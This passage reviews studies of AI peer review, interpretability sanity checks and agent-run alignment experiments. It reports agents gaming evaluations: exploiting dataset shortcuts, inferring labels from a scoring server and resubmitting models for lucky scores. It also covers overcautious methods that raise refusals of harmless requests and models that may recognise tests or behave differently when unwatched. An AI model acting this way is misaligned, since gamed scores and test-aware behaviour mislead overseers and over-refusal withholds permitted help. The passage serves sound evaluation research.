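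The models had their own advantage in scoring. According to the Russian science magazine N + 1, two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. Both judges come from the same company as the winner, but a fixed key leaves less room for favouritism, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored nearly as high, at 94%.

The models also reported flaws in 14% to 29% of cases where nobody had planted any. Some of these reports may have been correct, because even leading medical journals publish flawed papers. The flaw the models reported most often in the unaltered papers was that the conclusions went beyond the results.

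Clinical trials are unusually easy to check in this way because they follow strict and widely known rules. Machine-learning experiments have no equally detailed standard, and tests for deception in language models are even less standardized. None of the studies of machine-learning papers described above measured how many errors unaided human reviewers would find in the same papers.

### Judging what a flaw does to the conclusion

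In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested judgement more directly. They reconstructed experiment proposals from highly rated papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, then had a model make one small change to each that weakened the experiment. The median proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the median change affects 2% of the text. The most common kind of change, in about a fifth of the 1,858 pairs of original and altered proposals, adds a confound. Others give one method more tuning than its rival or use a metric that doesn't match the claim. Only 2.8% involve leakage.

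The model being tested sees the original and the altered proposal and has to choose the sounder one. It answers twice, with the order of the proposals swapped, and gets credit only if it is right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 77.9%.

Opus 4.6, an earlier model, was right in about 66% of single comparisons but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. The gap implies that in

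2 × (66 − 43) = 46%

of pairs, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. For nearly half of the pairs, then, its opinion of an experiment depended on which version it read first. This wasn't pure guessing, because a second model judged that in 92% of the cases where Opus 4.6 was right only once, its explanation had identified the planted flaw.

Models often identified a flaw and still preferred the flawed proposal. In one case, the altered version contained captions that leaked information to the method. The model called the leak minor and preferred this version because it disclosed the problem, while the original left the procedure unspecified. In another case, the model took a design's agreement with common practice as evidence that it was sound. Human reviewers could be swayed in the same way, especially in a field where most papers have the same flaw.

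The model did better when Ebadian and colleagues told it that one proposal had a flaw, and better still when they named the kind of flaw. Greenblatt's experience with the leaky dataset was similar. It therefore seems worth asking specific questions, such as whether a second difference between the conditions could explain the result. But such questions may also produce more false alarms. *Tampered ML* can't measure that, because one of the two proposals is always flawed.

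A real reviewer has no sound version of the proposal to compare it with. When models scored each proposal on its own, from 0 to 100, Opus 5 gave the original a higher average score than the altered version in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This is probably the most relevant figure for reviewing a single proposal from a research agent.

Two features of the benchmark make the models look worse than they are. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models had found easy. They also estimate from human checks that 14% of the pairs are not valid tests, often because the change was a reasonable alternative or a trade-off. When people reviewed pairs that three strong models had all failed, they judged about a third to be ambiguous or invalid, so even experts would disagree with the answer key in some cases.

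### What experts thought of AI reviews

Planted errors show what a reviewer misses but reveal little about its other comments. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the papers' official human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could read the supplementary files and, for 74% of the papers, the code.

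| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Newer models had trouble judging importance in *Tampered ML*, which may be because the tasks are quite different. Kim and colleagues limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms, which favored leaving out minor points, while human reviews contained 8.8 on average. A reviewer can also raise an important question about a paper without being able to tell whether the problem invalidates its conclusion.

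About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and experts judged 82% of these to be correct. But three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21% of comparisons, against 3% for pairs of human reviewers, which fits the evidence that judge models share errors.

In one example, an AI reviewer used a paper's code to confirm a weakness in its method for simulating molecules, which repeatedly solves an equation involving a matrix. The reviewer found the relevant lines, noticed that the program never checked whether the matrix was close to singular (a condition in which the equation has no reliable solution), and ran a small test that made the solver fail. A human reviewer with only the manuscript could have suspected this weakness but not confirmed it. The test ended in an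 error message, so the fault was easier to notice than a bug that silently returns a plausible but wrong number.

Kim and colleagues measured the quality of reviewers' criticisms. They didn't count the flaws that every reviewer missed, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in 82 real papers, so we can't estimate from their figures what share of invalid experiments review would catch. In a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to ICML 2026, reported by Qazinform, 35% said a Google review tool had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said its feedback had led them to run more experiments. The tool seems to have been useful to many of them, but the survey also didn't measure how many errors the tool missed.

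### Planted errors and the errors agents make

| Study | Where the flaws came from | What the reviewer saw | Main skill tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Research agents, with some planted by hand | Paper, with or without logs and code | Finding flaws in artifacts |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Models planted them in preprints | Paper | Spotting stated flaws |
| FLAWS | Planted in papers | Paper | Spotting stated flaws |
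| SPOT | Real errors in published papers | Paper | Spotting stated flaws |
| Clinical-trial preprint | Planted in trial reports | Paper | Spotting stated flaws |
| Ebadian and colleagues | A model planted them in proposals based on published papers | Two proposals, or one at a time | Judging what a flaw does to the conclusion |
| Kim and colleagues | Whatever the papers contained | Paper, supplements and often code | All three, but with no count of missed flaws |

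Of the studies in the table, only Luo and colleagues' used papers written by research agents. The team planted examples of leakage by hand, and their auditor was most accurate on this error, at 80.0%. It was less accurate on poor choice of benchmark (72.5%) and selection by test score (70.0%), errors the agents made on their own. This suggests that natural errors may be harder to catch, but the evidence is weak because the kinds of error differ and each accuracy, based on 200 projects, is uncertain by about six points either way.

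More generally, planted errors are probably easier to detect because they contradict something else in the paper. Someone who changes one number or sentence in a finished paper usually leaves the rest alone, so a reviewer can find the error by checking the paper for inconsistencies, without understanding the experiment. A natural design error tends to affect the whole study. For example, the lie-detector team believed that its probe detected deception, and everything it wrote would have agreed with that belief.

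The person or model that plants an error also has to know that it is an error. If a language model can think of a flaw and insert it, a similar model can probably recognise it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hidden errors that neither the agent nor its reviewers would recognise, and nobody can plant those.

Many errors that agents make should be easier to detect. The agents in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* often reported conclusions that their own final review had undermined, and a reviewer with the files should often be able to find such errors. The study's AI judge found most of the failures that experts had identified, though that list omits any they missed. Samsonau's linter also found most of the bugs planted in generated programs, but nobody knows what share of the bugs in real papers it found.

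None of these figures gives the detection rate d, the share of invalid AI-written experiments that reviewers catch. To measure it, somebody would have to collect agent papers with their code and logs, run new experiments to establish which of the original ones were invalid, and show the papers to reviewers who didn't know the results. SPOT comes closest to this for human papers, since the errors in its dataset had already led to a correction or retraction. A collection of agent papers would also have to include experiments that looked sound to everyone until a further test contradicted them.

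## Whether controls and held-out tests catch what review misses

Some faults show up only when somebody runs another experiment, such as the test on matched pairs that exposed the invented lie detector.

### Six checks on a lie detector

Researchers have a handful of standard checks that can make an invalid experiment fail. Applied to the lie detector, they would work like this:

| Check | What should happen | Fault it can expose | Fault it misses |
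|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure | The probe scores about 50% | Test labels leaking into training or selection | A confound such as length |
| Use a model with random weights | The score falls sharply | A signal in the text that needs nothing the model learned | A signal the model did learn, but of something else, such as role-play |
| Try a trivial baseline | It scores far below the probe | Whatever shortcut the baseline uses | Shortcuts nobody tried |
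| Plant an effect of known size | The probe finds it | A method too weak to support a negative result | Failure on natural effects unlike the planted one |
| Have another team rewrite the code | Both versions agree | Silent bugs in one version | Design flaws, and bugs in shared libraries |
| Collect a fresh dataset | The score holds up | Memorised examples, lucky selection, quirks of the old data | Quirks that the new data share |

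Shuffled labels leave nothing to learn, so a good score on them means something has leaked. Suppose the team searches 10,000 activations for the one that best separates lies from truth, and mistakenly searches on its 100 test transcripts. With shuffled labels, a typical activation would be right about 50 times, but the best of the 10,000 would be right about 69 times by chance. A score of 69% on meaningless labels would expose the mistake. The same check would miss the length problem, because shuffling breaks the label's link to length as well as its link to deception. The probe's score would drop to 50% whether it had learned length or deception.

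*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes turning such checks into a formal test. (The title alludes to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" with a careless statistical analysis.) The researcher builds many null models, versions of the system without the mechanism under study, and applies the same method to each. If the real system scores T and B null models score T₁ to T_B, the usual estimate of how often chance would do as well is

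p = (1 + number of null scores ≥ T) / (1 + B)

If none of 99 null models reaches T, p is 1/100. The result depends on the choice of null model. Random weights would probably have exposed the length problem, since even an untrained network's activations carry some information about its input. Random weights wouldn't have helped if the probe had been detecting role-play, which a trained model may well represent and an untrained one doesn't. The score would have fallen on the untrained networks, as the team hoped, and the team would have become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

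Planted effects have a similar weakness. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to have a known flaw and call the result a model organism. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), what interpretability tools can find in these models depends strongly on the method used to train in the flaw. A tool that finds a flaw planted one way may therefore miss the same flaw planted another way, let alone one that arose naturally.

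### Saliency maps that ignored the model

The best-known failure on a random-weights check involved saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer. A map that reflects what the classifier learned should change substantially. The maps from some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, barely changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a classifier.

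People had found those maps convincing because they outlined the right object. Other methods, including plain gradients, passed the check, but passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map could still be a poor explanation.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Seven years later, researchers ran much the same check on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations x from a large dictionary of directions dⱼ:

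x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Only a few of the weights zⱼ may be nonzero at any time. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry, or latent, will stand for one concept, perhaps even deception. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers have a language model read text that activates a latent and write a short explanation of it. Another model then uses the explanation to predict where the latent will be active. The auto-interpretability score is the success rate of these predictions.

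Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the autoencoders' latents got similar interpretability scores for the trained and random versions. As a further control, the researchers gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared, so the input had no consistent structure. Scores then fell to about chance, so the procedure can give low scores when there is nothing to find. The random models' scores probably reflect structure in the text itself, which random weights partly preserve.

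A forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, produced a good explanation for the similar scores. Many latents in a model with random weights respond to a single token, such as "file", and "active on this token" is the easiest explanation to test. One reply pointed out that Anthropic had tried random weights on a one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-token latents, but could make little sense of the others.

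Heap and colleagues found a similar difference when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract, but not in random models. They claim only that a high average score isn't evidence that sparse autoencoders have found something real in trained models, not that the autoencoders find nothing real. The critics mostly accept this narrower claim, so the two sides are closer than the early reaction suggested. The score also mixes the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the latent, so a better explainer could raise it without any change to the autoencoder, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*.

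In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used both a planted effect and a random baseline. For the planted effect, they generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variation in the data, which would look fairly good on real activations. One of those three recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common directions.

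Nobody could have discovered this by reading a paper about real activations, because nobody knows the true directions in a real model. The planted data are simpler than real activations because their directions switch on independently of one another. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the directions harder to recover.

The random baseline used autoencoders trained on real models, with some parts prevented from learning. In one version, every direction had to stay close to its random starting point. This version scored 0.88 for auto-interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, and explained 79% of the variation, compared with 85%. It did as well as or better than the trained version on a test of editing one fact in the model while leaving related facts alone.

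"Close to random" still leaves considerable room for learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so the learned part can have a length of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, against 0.8 for the random part. When the team froze the directions completely, the explained variation fell to 58% and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, so both measures evidently respond to learning. On a third measure, isolating a concept in a single latent, frozen and trained autoencoders both scored 0.70 at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

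### Weak-to-strong supervision with agents

Controls of this kind test one method at a time, but agents that optimise a score may try hundreds. Anthropic's April 2026 weak-to-strong experiment is the best-documented case.

The experiment stands in for a future problem: people may have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A small, weak model plays the part of the people. It labels a set of examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model, the student, learns from those labels. The ceiling is the score the strong model gets when it learns from correct labels instead. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

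PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 75% has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes. Dividing by the gap also magnifies noise. In this example, a student that scores one percentage point higher by luck gains 0.05 in PGR.

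Wen and colleagues used two open models from Alibaba, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. On this task, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

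The PGR of 0.97 was measured on held-out data, some of it from different sources than the training data. But the agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore the best result of a long search on the same data, while the human figure came from a much shorter search.

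Some gains in the experiment had nothing to do with weak supervision. The agents exploited shortcuts in the datasets. They also tried many random seeds and used the luckiest model to train the next generation, which compounded the luck. In a few cases they used the server's feedback to work out correct labels. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

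### Why out-of-distribution tests missed the shortcuts

Wen and colleagues included out-of-distribution tests to catch methods that relied on shortcuts. These tests use data from another source or of another difficulty, where quirks of the training data aren't expected to occur. Some of these methods still passed.

In two cases, the out-of-distribution test changed the problems but apparently left the shortcut intact. In mathematics, one shortcut was to pick the most frequent answer to a problem, which also tends to be right on the AIME competition problems used in the test. In coding, the agents grouped candidate solutions by which language model seemed to have written them, then favoured the groups with more correct solutions. The test used harder problems from the same collection. The same models probably wrote those solutions too, in which case the grouping would have worked just as well.

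These methods did pick correct answers, so their scores were accurate, but the scores weren't evidence for the claim that a strong model can learn from a weak teacher. One control would be to replace the weak teacher's labels with random ones and repeat the training. A method that depends on the teacher should get much worse, while one that picks the most frequent answer would score about the same.

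A better test was to try the methods on different tasks. Because the agents had found so many shortcuts in mathematics and coding, Wen and colleagues ran the main search only on chat preferences and kept the other two tasks for later. They then tested two of the agents' methods on those tasks, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked in mathematics but failed in coding, because it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

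In the experiment's most realistic test, they also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original search, while another method reached 0.97. The team also suspects that asking Sonnet 4 only for a one-token choice between A and B produced poor preference signals. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the agents' methods work at that scale.

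### Ten alignment failures in August 2026

The follow-up study by Chen and colleagues, whose agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, had more layers of testing. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They trained small open models and tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

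headroom closed = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that did very well on two benchmarks but made no improvement on a third scored zero. The winning methods' shares ranged from 26% of the headroom for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

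Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training, and the system froze that text, so the agent couldn't adjust its hypothesis to fit the result. The winners then faced three further tests.

The first was a benchmark held out from the agents. On it, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. If training had made no difference and the ten comparisons were independent, this would happen about one time in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰).

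The researchers next tested the models with Petri, an auditing tool, in conversations of one, three and five turns. One language model invents a scenario and tries to provoke the misbehaviour, and a judge model rates the worst thing the tested model does from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation. The researchers had used held-out scores to choose among the leading methods for this test, so the held-out benchmark was no longer independent, though the audit still was.

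Finally, the researchers repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement on the held-out benchmarks remained. The largest had about 14 billion parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026.

### Gains that disappeared on other benchmarks

A further experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how much the extra benchmarks mattered. One team of agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second, and it made performance worse on a third (−11.9%). Three larger teams each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark, and each winning method produced an average change close to zero on the benchmarks its team hadn't optimised.

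A paper that reported only the 70.9% could have been accurate and had flawless code. The held-out benchmarks exposed the problem in all four cases. This result can't be used to estimate the correction rate c (the share of missed errors that later tests expose), because the researchers deliberately set up the kind of fault that other benchmarks easily detect.

Other jailbreak benchmarks can't be relied on to detect a model that simply refuses more requests of every kind, because refusing improves its score on all of them. Detecting this requires a test with harmless requests. In a separate run, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring method got 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun to refuse too many harmless requests. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected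 methods, 69 had failed the check for refusals.

The method that passed had a refusal rating slightly above the limit, and it passed only because the limit lay at the very edge of the rating's margin of error. The drops in instruction-following in the main study passed the ability check in much the same way.

The leaderboard also became a worse guide near the top. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different positions on it. Lower audit scores are safer:

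| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement in the audit came from the lower half of the leaderboard. The gains above the median may have been luck, specific to the benchmarks, or real but too small to detect with 100 conversations per method. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

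### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for training methods from 28 people, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The team then implemented the ideas and scored them with the same tests. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

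The agents had a large advantage because they could see results and try again. Their figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods per failure, while each person submitted a written plan without running anything. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. A researcher with a few attempts might have fixed that kind of problem quickly. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can search through many methods once people have chosen good benchmarks, not as a direct comparison between agents and people.

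The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began with one of the researchers' proposals as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

The study is also limited to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. It checks abilities in just three areas and doesn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but nobody knows how many cases it missed.

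In its most ambitious experiment, the study had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent was optimising the Petri audit itself, the audit could not serve as an independent test. This result is therefore weaker evidence than the results on small models, even though the model being trained is much closer to one that people use.

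### When every held-out test is a proxy

All these tests are proxies for how a model behaves in use. A higher score on the benchmarks that agents optimised could mean that the model has become safer, that the method has exploited quirks of those benchmarks, or that it has exploited something all such tests have in common, for example by making the model better at recognising tests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before a new held-out test there is a 50% chance that a method really works, a 30% chance that it exploits quirks of the old benchmarks, and a 20% chance that it exploits a feature common to all the tests. The method would pass the new test 90% of the time if it really works, 10% of the time if it exploits the quirks, and 90% of the time if it exploits the common feature.

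| Held-out tests passed | Model is safer | Quirks of the old benchmarks | Feature common to all the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 68% | 5% | 27% |
| 2 | 71% | 1% | 28% |
| 5 | 71% | 0% | 29% |

The first held-out test nearly rules out the second explanation. The next few add almost no information, and no number of them would raise the probability that the model is safer above 71%. A different kind of test could raise it further. For example, if a safer model passed the new test 90% of the time and a model that had only learned to recognise tests passed it 20% of the time, one success after the second row would raise the probability to about 92%.

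The tests that have exposed the most each checked a rival explanation that somebody had to identify first. Length-matched transcripts distinguished deception from length, random rewards distinguished learning from a change of habits, and harmless requests distinguished safety from general refusal. In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues tried to rule out test recognition by rejecting methods that increased it. But a judge model rated recognition from the audit conversations, so a model that recognised a test without showing it could presumably have passed.

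Whether researchers can test for a failure without relying on proxies depends on the failure. Sycophancy and hallucination occur in ordinary conversations, so a developer can compare benchmark results with samples of real use. If a claim of success is mistaken, somebody will usually notice before it does much damage. A model that misbehaves only when the stakes are high and nobody seems to be watching would provide few real examples, so the next held-out test would probably be another simulation.
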